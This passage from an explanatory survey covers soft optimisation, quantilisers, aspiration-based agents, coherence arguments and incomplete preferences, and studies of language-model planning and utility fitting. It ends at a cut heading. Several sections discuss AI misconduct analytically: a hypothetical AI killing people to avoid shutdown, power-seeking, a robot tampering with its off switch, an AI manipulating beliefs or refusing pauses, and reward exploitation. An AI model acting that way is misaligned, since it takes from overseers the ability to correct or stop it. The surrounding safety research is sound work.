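Khalaf and colleagues tested their tuning method on soft best-of-n selection, which picks one of n answers by soft argmax. In one experiment with 60,000 answers, they reversed the relation between rating and true value for the top 5%. Once n reached about 50, a well-chosen temperature gave results about 10% better than taking the top-rated answer. They then tried graders trained on another model's preferences, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When stronger selection began to make results worse, tuning the temperature kept them at their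 peak. Tuning requires some true ratings, which may be expensive to get.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) kept argmax but changed the ratings. They trained a small network to predict the grader's internal numbers for typical answers. When this network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty from the answer's rating. On a set of school maths problems, ordinary selection by a grader peaked at 79.3% accuracy but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

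The results were less reassuring on a different set of reasoning problems. With 512 answers to choose from, using the grader's ratings alone led to a correct choice 1.7% of the time, and adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%. Ignoring the grader and choosing the most typical answer was correct 22.1% of the time. If the grader is poor enough, giving its ratings any weight can lead to worse choices.

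Other researchers have used thresholds. The method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) pursues a main objective and only requires that secondary qualities, such as harmlessness, score above a minimum. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) gives evidence for setting a safety threshold. The share of safe answers rose sharply as scores approached the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%. Requiring higher scores would therefore have gained little, but about one in ten of the answers that passed was unsafe.

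### Aspirations in place of a utility function

All these designs still use at least one rating where higher is better. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his colleagues have tried to do without such ratings. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, which describes their project, says the project avoids the concept of a utility function altogether.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the user gives the agent some quantities to track and a set of acceptable expected totals, called the aspiration set. For a shopping trip, the quantities could be the number of oranges, o, the number of apples, a, and the cost in euros, c. A request for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each becomes:

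o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10, c ≤ 10

The agent has no reason to buy an eleventh apple or to look for the cheapest fruit in the world. It works out what to do as follows:

1. Starting from the end of the task and working backwards, it calculates which expected totals it could still reach from each state and after each action.
2. It picks a candidate action by any method the designer likes.
3. If that action would miss the aspiration, it finds other actions that would miss in other directions, and sets the probability of each so that the average is acceptable.
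4. It carries out one of these actions, observes the result, and sets a new aspiration for the rest of the task.

Suppose an agent should collect ten diamonds on average. Digging in the north would yield between 12 and 20, depending on what it did next, and digging in the south would yield between 0 and 6. The agent goes north with a probability of two-thirds and then aims for 12, or goes south with a probability of one-third and then aims for 6, which gives an average of 10.

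Only the average total is guaranteed, so Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total less variable. They also suggest avoiding states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable, and staying close to what people usually do. They advise against maximising any of these safety scores, because a maximiser could exploit their flaws too, and propose a soft choice instead.

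The method has so far needed a small, fully known world in which no state recurs. When it tracks only one quantity, it also calculates the policies that would maximise and minimise that quantity, to find the range of possible values, but it normally follows neither. So an agent can know how to maximise something without doing so.

### Where the base distribution comes from

In his first essay on graders, Turner asked what a quantiliser's base distribution and cut-off should be. If every sequence of actions were equally likely, nearly all plans would be useless, and he doubted that any cut-off would leave mostly plans that make real diamonds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Picking at random would not protect against a heap that was half rotten, and the paper also asks where trusted distributions come from.

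Gillen answered that the distribution should imitate people, or at least contain plans whose results people can evaluate, and that uncertainty about the utility function should determine the cut-off. This is a reasonable answer for tasks people already do. But the guarantee depends on how rare disasters are, and an imitation of people may be inaccurate about very rare behaviour. Gillen also acknowledged that his bound means little in situations that never occur in the training data.

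### Dangerous plans that pass

An agent that only aims to reach a threshold can still choose a dangerous plan. One commenter imagined an AI that wants to make only a few trillion paperclips. If people might shut it down, killing them could be the most reliable way to reach its target.

Turner has argued that many kinds of decision-maker tend to seek power, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers quantilisers as well as maximisers. Part of the argument relies on counting outcomes. Suppose staying switched on leads to 99 possible outcomes and shutting down leads to one. If utilities are assigned to the outcomes at random, an agent that picks any acceptable outcome will stay on 99% of the time. The result is weaker for a quantiliser whose base distribution makes resisting shutdown very unlikely, because the quantiliser can raise that probability only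 by a limited factor.

A member of the aspirations project accepted that this argument applies to satisficers and quantilisers, and said that the project recommended neither. He wanted agents to choose plans by explicit safety criteria, because randomness alone isn't enough. Much of the difficulty then lies in writing those criteria. For example, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that softly maximises a measure of how much power people have. The paper acknowledges that such an AI might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused, if doing so increased the measure.

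### Many decisions

A one-in-1,000 risk is small for a single decision, but over 1,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Harm can also come from a combination of individually ordinary actions. With q at 1%, each action can become up to 100 times as likely. A particular series of ten can therefore become up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely, which is too loose a limit to be useful.

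Taylor recognised that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One remedy is to quantilise once, over complete courses of action, so that the 1/q limit covers the whole series. Gillen suggested that the agent could still choose its actions one at a time, as long as each choice took the earlier ones into account and followed the right overall distribution. A commenter doubted that a real planner could often split the distribution that exactly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that an agent can calculate such a policy efficiently, but assumes that the harms from different decisions are independent, which excludes a disaster that builds up from many harmless-looking steps.

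### What the limits cost

A quantiliser with q = 1% does about as well as the best of a hundred attempts by whoever supplied the base distribution. That may be good enough for booking a trip. But if people would find a working cure for a disease only once in 10¹² attempts, q has to be around 10⁻¹² for the agent to find it reliably. The harm could then be up to 10¹² times that of the base distribution, so the guarantee would no longer rule out even common kinds of disaster.

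*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects agents that optimise less strongly to perform significantly worse, because the limit restricts all of their planning, not just the harmful part. It doesn't expect the method to be worth this loss of performance. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead training looks, and cites a 2025 experiment in which this prevented language-model agents from learning to exploit their reward over several steps. Gillen thought soft optimisation was promising, but admitted that the loss of capability would tempt people to bypass it.

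## Agents whose preferences have gaps

If coherence arguments are right, a capable agent has a reason to become a maximiser even if its designers built it to optimise less, because it would otherwise accept what it considers losses when it could avoid them. The most promising counterexample is an agent whose preferences have gaps, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

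### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Coherence arguments draw on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
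- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble on X to a gamble on Y, provided that both have the same chance of success and both give Z otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

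According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

We can derive the utilities from the preferences. Suppose we give a dry coastal walk a utility of 1 and a wet one a utility of 0, then look for the chance of dry weather at which Anna would be indifferent between the walk and lunch at home. That chance is two-thirds, so lunch has a utility of 2/3. This agrees with her original scale, on which the walk scored 10 if dry and 1 if wet, and lunch scored 7, since 1 + 9 × 2/3 = 7. Her brother Tom would give the same answer, because his family rule switches from cooking to walking at the same chance of dry weather. The theorem therefore gives them the same utilities, even though Tom, unlike Anna, has never done the sums.

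The theorem describes preferences and doesn't specify an algorithm. It shows that ten utilities are enough to determine how an agent that satisfies the axioms ranks the infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes. "Maximise expected utility" is odd as advice, because an agent that satisfies the axioms already does so, and one that violates them has no utility function to maximise.

### A penny for the same slice of pizza

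The theorem doesn't say why an agent should satisfy the axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a well-known answer in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and the following happens:

1. She pays a penny to have pineapple instead.
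2. Someone offers her onion in place of the pineapple at no charge, and she accepts.
3. Someone offers her mushroom in place of the onion, and she accepts again.

She now has her original slice and one penny less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Her strategy was dominated, meaning another available strategy (here, refusing to trade) was better in some way she cares about and worse in none.

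The same reasoning applies to rates of exchange. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then an orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing. Her first trade made sense only if an orange was worth at least four apples, and her second only if it was worth at most two. Yudkowsky argues that if no consistent set of relative values fits an agent's trades, the agent could have traded differently and ended up with more of everything.

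Probabilities have to be consistent too. Someone who thought a coin had a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails might pay 60p for a bet that pays £1 on heads and 70p for one that pays £1 on tails. She would spend £1.30 and get back £1 whichever way the coin landed.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that anyone has a utility function written down in their head. A hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more than $600,000. His choices would fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well, and he might refuse to think about a price at all. Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he expects a powerful AI to look coherent to people, because they couldn't spot its remaining mistakes.

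One reader questioned whether the person with the pizza must regard her penny as wasted. Every swap was an improvement by her own preferences, so it isn't obvious why she should give more weight to the overall loss.

### Every agent maximises something

Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in 2018. If a utility function can depend on everything that has happened, including the agent's own actions, then every possible agent maximises one. The construction takes one line:

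U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Consider a robot that does nothing but twitch. It scores one point for every twitch, so over 100 steps it gets 100 points, the highest possible total. But it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, and it won't take any precautions against breaking down. (If the agent's actions can affect how long it runs, the function should also give zero for every step after a departure from its usual behaviour. Otherwise a single departure could pay for itself by extending the run.)

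The person with the pizza can be counted as coherent in the same way. Perhaps she values a history in which she swaps mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, and is happy to pay a penny for it. Shah concluded that being a maximiser in this sense doesn't make an agent goal-directed or dangerous.

The claim is no longer trivial if utility can depend only on the state of the world at a given time, such as which slice she has, and the state contains no record of her actions. No such function could give onion a higher utility than pineapple, pineapple a higher one than mushroom, and mushroom a higher one than onion. But this restriction is an extra assumption about what the agent cares about, and it would also exclude some sensible preferences, such as Anna's wish to be honest with her brother.

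*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argued against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She defends the existence of such a force, which is a weaker claim than that every capable agent must end up goal-directed.

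In a later discussion, another critic argued that training would eliminate strange preferences over histories, because reinforcement learning that grades outcomes will penalise an agent for going round in circles even if the agent prefers to. A reader replied that this is a good argument, but that it relies on facts about training to show that the agent cares about outcomes. Shah had already agreed that people will probably build goal-directed systems, and denied only that the theorem proves it.

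### Indifference and gaps

Even preferences about outcomes alone can be incomplete without being circular. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley explains that a gap in preferences, unlike indifference, can persist when one option is slightly improved. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, so adding a dollar to one pot makes them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not make them prefer that option.

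Suppose Anna is choosing between a career in accounting (A), the same career at slightly lower pay (A⁻), and a career in music (B). She cares about pay and about how much she would love the work, but she has no exact rate of exchange between them. In a model that Thornley has used for such cases, she prefers one career to another only if it scores higher at both ends of a range of weights. Suppose love of the work counts for between 40% and 60% of the total:

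| Career | Pay | Love of the work | Total if love counts for 40% | Total if love counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accounting | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| A⁻: accounting at lower pay | 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| B: music | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Anna prefers A to A⁻ because A scores higher with either weight. She has no preference between A and B, or between A⁻ and B, because which one scores higher depends on the weight. No single utility function can represent these preferences. If having no preference meant equal utility, A and A⁻ would both have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, even though Anna prefers A.

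Economists have studied incomplete preferences since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann published a theory of utility without completeness. Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms gives an agent a set of expected utilities instead of one. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls completeness dubious even as a standard for rational people.

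### From A to B to A⁻

In 1997, Ruth Chang, another philosopher, described a money pump for agents whose preferences have gaps. Anna has an accounting job, A. She can swap it for the music job, B, and later swap B for A⁻. She knows all this in advance. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she will end up doing the same accounting for less money.

This money pump is "non-forcing" because Anna's preferences allow her to lose out but don't compel her to. If she tossed a coin at each choice, she would have a one-in-four chance of ending up with A⁻. Thornley proposes a rule that reduces this chance to zero, which is that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Anna turned down A when she took the music job, and she likes A⁻ less than A, so she stays in music.

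Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose Anna has turned down A and now has to choose between two jobs, X and Y. The rule forbids X because it is worse than A, but Anna likes Y even less than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. Anna would have foreseen that turning down A would leave her with only worse options, so she would have kept A and never faced this choice.

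The rule doesn't work as well for circular preferences. Under the rule, the person with the onion pizza would have to refuse the last swap, because it would leave her with mushroom and one penny less, and she has already turned down mushroom with the penny. But she prefers mushroom to onion, so refusing would go against her preference. Anna has no preference between music and the lower-paid accounting job, so for her the rule only settles a choice that her preferences leave open.

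### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley defines a coherence theorem as a theorem stating that an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He checked the theorems that people had cited and found none that fits this definition. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses or exploitation. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments, such as the one about the coin, do involve losses, but they restrict only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

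One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and have something to do with coherence. Thornley replied that he was using earlier writers' definition of "coherence theorem", so this dispute is mostly about wording. The commenter also found completeness (having no gaps in one's preferences) reasonable, and asked for an example of a powerful and economically useful system that lacked it. That request is fair, because showing that gaps are possible doesn't show that capable systems will have them.

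Money-pump arguments still offer a case for the axioms, and a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends one for each axiom. He argues that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms, whereas the claim about AI is a prediction that advanced systems will satisfy them. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, the others don't apply to an agent with gaps. Thornley thinks the argument for completeness does fail, because it assumes that the agent won't follow a rule like Anna's. The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximises expected utility.

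A separate objection to independence is that the usual money pump against agents that violate it works only if the agent changes its choice after learning the outcome of a chance event. An updateless agent chooses at the start a policy for every eventuality and follows it whatever it learns, so it avoids the loss.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes holds a job offer in accounting and which holds one in music. Someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand envelope. However the coin landed, Anna has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. But the left-hand envelope gives her the same chance of each job, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality therefore requires her to prefer it. This restricts how she may choose between gambles, but it doesn't require her to rank accounting against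 music.

### Petersen's proof

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turned a rule like Anna's into a formal theory. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences would allow it to.

Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly beat at an earlier point. He proved that an agent can be invulnerable, even under uncertainty, by using this rule to plan backwards from the end of a decision problem. The agent's preferences don't have to be complete, or even transitive, as long as they have no cycles that contain a strict preference.

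The proof refutes the claim that any agent with gaps in its preferences must risk pursuing dominated strategies. But after enough decisions, such an agent might behave exactly like one with complete preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling. For example, once Anna has turned down accounting for music, she will refuse the lower-paid accounting job every time, just as she would if she preferred the music job.

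He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily. For agents that don't know what choices are coming, Petersen proved that no gaps close if no new options appear. If they do, the number of options the agent can't compare limits how many gaps close, however many choices it makes.

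A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought this moved the problem instead of solving it, because the agent in effect settles all its preferences when it picks its first plan. That objection is partly right within a single long plan. But an agent that picks its first plan at random could pick a different one on another occasion, unlike an agent with a strict preference. Another critic argued that for any capable agent with gaps, someone could easily build an equally capable and often simpler agent without them. This argument is compatible with Petersen's proof and may be a better reason to expect complete preferences than the threat of exploitation.

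### A committee with a veto

One possible explanation for gaps comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who suggested in 2019 that an agent with gaps is like a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change. The two right-hand columns of Anna's table could represent two such members, or subagents. One gives more weight to pay and the other to love of the work. Both approve a move from A⁻ to A, but one of them vetoes any move between accounting and music.

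Wentworth showed that committees like this can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. His main real-world example was a financial market. Nobody can reliably exploit an efficient market, yet it has no utility function of its own, because what it will buy depends on how earlier trades have divided wealth among its members. He thought people might be similar. Richard Ngo's idea of coalitional agency also treats an agent as a group of subagents. One reader observed that the model's results depend mostly on the veto, since subagents that decided by majority vote could have quite different preferences.

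Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the subagents would do better by signing a contract, and that the contract would turn the committee into a single maximiser. Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza:

| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

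John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, which John vetoes. The other half of the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni, which David vetoes. David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both gave up their vetoes, they would get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which would raise David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

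Giving up both vetoes doesn't always benefit both people. If anchovy is offered only a quarter of the time and pepperoni the rest, doing so would cut David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25, so he would refuse. A randomised contract solves this. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability one-third. They then get anchovy three-quarters of the time, as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining quarter. David's expected utility rises to 2.75 and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

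Once the pair have settled which vetoes to give up, they have a complete ranking of the pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with similar gaps in its preferences will also tend to commit itself to more complete ones. They present this as an intuitive argument and acknowledge that it assumes the subagents agree about which trades are likely. It also assumes that the subagents think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

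### Who gains from filling the gaps?

Thornley replied that the friends lose out because of their veto rule. Under his broader rule, which also covers missed gains, an agent shouldn't make a series of trades if another available series would lead to a result that at least one of its utility functions rates higher and none rates lower. It can choose freely among the remaining series. If the friends had mushroom and knew they could trade it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, this rule would stop them from keeping mushroom. They would make at least the first trade without having to rank mushroom against anchovy.

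He then argued that an agent that foresees the trades doesn't need to change its preferences, because it can avoid the loss by following the rule. If the agent doesn't foresee them, it has no reason to change its preferences, because it won't realise that it has missed anything.

Wentworth answered that agents are usually somewhere in between, because they know that opportunities may come up but not which ones. Thornley extended the rule to such cases by treating each choice as a gamble over what might follow. Suppose taking the music job would give Anna a small chance of later being offered an accounting job at higher pay. One commenter argued that keeping her current accounting job would then be a mistake, because taking the music job would lead either to better-paid accounting or to a job she doesn't rank below her current one. Thornley thought she could reasonably have no preference between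 the two choices, since she would probably end up in music, and being unable to rank music against accounting is different from finding them equally good.

A designer, or a training process, could still give a short-sighted agent complete preferences to save it from losses it can't foresee. Thornley accepted this, but pointed out that the pressure then comes from outside the agent, and that designers who want the gaps could try to keep them. The benefit also depends on which trades are likely. Suppose the agent will have one chance to trade for something better, and is equally likely to need A or B for the trade. If it picks A with probability p, it misses the chance with probability 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing it to one option in advance wouldn't help.

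### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley wants to keep the gaps because they might make an AI willing to let people shut it down. He proposes agents that lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agents would still have ordinary preferences between trajectories of the same length.

Suppose a robot makes one diamond an hour. It has an even chance of running for four hours or eight, depending on whether someone presses its off switch. By tampering with the switch, it could raise the chance of running for eight hours to 90%, but it would lose an hour's work.

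| Choice | Diamonds in a short run | Diamonds in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 8 | 50% | 6.0 |
| Tamper with it | 3 | 7 | 90% | 6.6 |

A robot that maximises expected diamonds tampers with the switch. Thornley's agent compares runs only with others of the same length, and tampering leaves it with one fewer diamond whether the run is short or long. It sees no benefit in making a long run more likely, provided that its lack of preference between short and long runs carries over to gambles in this way.

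Indifference wouldn't be enough to prevent tampering. A robot that was indifferent between four diamonds in a short run and eight in a long run would prefer nine in a long run to the four, so it would have a reason to tamper whenever a long run offered a little more. If the robot instead has a preference gap between the four and the eight, it can also lack a preference between the four and the nine.

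In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents in small grid worlds. They reduced an agent's reward if it repeatedly chose trajectories of the same length, so it did best by varying the length and pursuing its goal effectively each time. The agents learned to do both. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish what the agents want, because an agent that simply wanted as much of this reward as possible would also vary the length.

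Thornley has also acknowledged a serious limitation. An agent has a reason to protect its preference for X over Y, but no reason to protect a gap between them. If an agent with such a gap came to prefer X, it would start choosing X every time, and its present preferences give it no reason to avoid that. So it might let its gaps close, and it could then lose its willingness to shut down. Thornley has considered training the agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

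Developers might also close the gaps deliberately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) discusses training a model until it no longer violates chosen axioms, which would make its choices fit a standard of rationality without anyone specifying its utility function. If completeness were among the axioms, the model would lose the gaps that Thornley's proposal depends on, even if they had never made it worse off.

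## Language-model agents

Developers make a language model by training a neural network to predict text, then training it further to give answers people like and to finish tasks. They don't write down its preferences, whether complete or incomplete. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes text, a program carries out any action specified in the text, and the model reads the result before writing more.

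Suppose an agent has to fix a program that prints the wrong date. It reads the code, writes that the time zone may be at fault, changes a line and runs some tests. Two of them fail, so it writes that its guess was wrong and tries something else. It produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It may mention two or three alternatives, but it seldom compares many unless its developers add a procedure such as best-of-n selection. The same network proposes each idea and judges it, with some help from the tests. Training has shaped both abilities by strengthening whatever reasoning led to good results. The agent's values are much harder to identify than the way it plans.

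### Rhymes chosen in advance

A network that writes one token at a time might not plan at all. When writing a line of verse, it could choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet about a man who sees a carrot and has "to grab it". The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit.

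To see how it got there, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the network out of 30 million features, many of which become active for a particular concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then changed these features in the real model:

- Suppressing "rabbit" led the model towards a line that ended in "habit", with different words on the way there.
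- Replacing both words with "green" changed the ending only if the researchers did it at the line break. The same change at other positions had no effect.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word. The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. A line about a peaceful night, for example, became one about a green meadow.

These experiments are good evidence of planning, because changing the intended ending also changed the words that led up to it. The model had two candidate endings active at once, but the experiments don't show how it chose between them. The plan was also only one line long. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their features may not have captured the plan.

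Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, also looked for rhyme planning in three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then altered the models' internal numbers to test whether this information affected the rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. So not every capable language model plans a rhyme at the line break, though the probe results alone would have suggested that they all do.

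Agents also write out plans that people can read, but these don't always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. It had actually used a different method, in which some features computed that the sum was near 92 and others computed that it ended in 5.

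### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often a model would choose one outcome over another.

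They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution. If outcome x has a mean utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the chance of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1.0, another outcome has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula then predicts that the language model will choose the parrot 73% of the time. Fitting means adjusting all the means and variances until such predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

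The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models, whose preferences also contained fewer cycles. The largest models' preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

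These results support the claim that larger models choose as if they maximise expected utility, at least when they answer short questions. They are much weaker evidence about how the models make those choices. Anna's brother Tom made choices that fitted her table perfectly without calculating a utility. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes that recovered the fitted utilities from a model's internal numbers, but Ma and Rui's result shows that a network may not use everything a probe can read.

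One objection is that a model's stated preferences can shift with the wording of the question, so the fitted utilities may partly reflect how the questions were asked. Mazeika and colleagues expected answers to vary with framing, so they asked each question with the options in both orders. But a model that always answers "A" would then pick each outcome half the time, and the fit would treat it as indifferent, just like a model that finds the two outcomes equally good. Averaging over different wordings has a similar drawback. If a model's preference reverses when the wording changes, the average describes neither answer.

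"Utility Engineering" calculates from GPT-4o's answers that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper acknowledges that the model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly. The paper takes the calculated rate to be the model's implicit value, but a critic could just as well take the denial as the better evidence. Neither the rate nor the denial establishes what the model would do if it had to allocate medical supplies.

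A forced choice also can't reveal a gap in preferences. If Anna had to answer "A" or "B" when asked about accounting and music, she would name one, even though she has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues took decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences and no reason to be decisive. To detect a gap, they would have needed to improve one option slightly and check whether the model still had no preference.

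The same study contains evidence against treating the utilities as fixed over time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, in which the value of money falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more gradually. Suppose a sum that arrives after t months is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.1t. An agent with this curve would take $1,000 now over $1,080 next month, since the larger sum is worth only about $982 to it. But it would choose $1,080 in thirteen months over $1,000 in twelve. If it used the same curve a year later, it would reverse that choice, so it would abandon its own plans even though its answers on a single day could be consistent.

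### Consistent and inconsistent errors

One-letter answers leave out most of what an agent does. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how consistent models are when they reason at length or carry out long tasks. They divided a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias but a variance of 16. A model that alternates between 10 and 14 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0%, 100% and 50% in these examples.

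They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which stronger models have since overtaken. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge and repairs to real software. (For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that applies to probabilities.)

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but substantially more incoherent.

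As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding, since choosing between two short descriptions takes little reasoning and is closer to an easy question than to a long task.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In larger networks, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

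Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that language models don't optimise anything by default, and that making them do so takes considerable effort. Systems that optimise a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. But the same is true of systems that play chess well, and training produces those. The argument is therefore stronger against the idea that intelligent systems automatically maximise than against the idea that training will make them do so.

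The conclusion also depends on measuring variance as a share of error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large one has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8. Incoherence is then 40% for the small model and 80% for the large one, even though the large model's answers vary far less. Bias also doesn't always come from a wrong goal, since a model that always miscounts the letters in a word is biased too. And an agent with a fixed goal could show variance if it tried a different approach each time and some of them failed.

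Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers, and instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in most of them. But an agent usually can't average over several attempts when an action is hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks matched what people intended. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias will dominate after all, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

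### Score, habit or task

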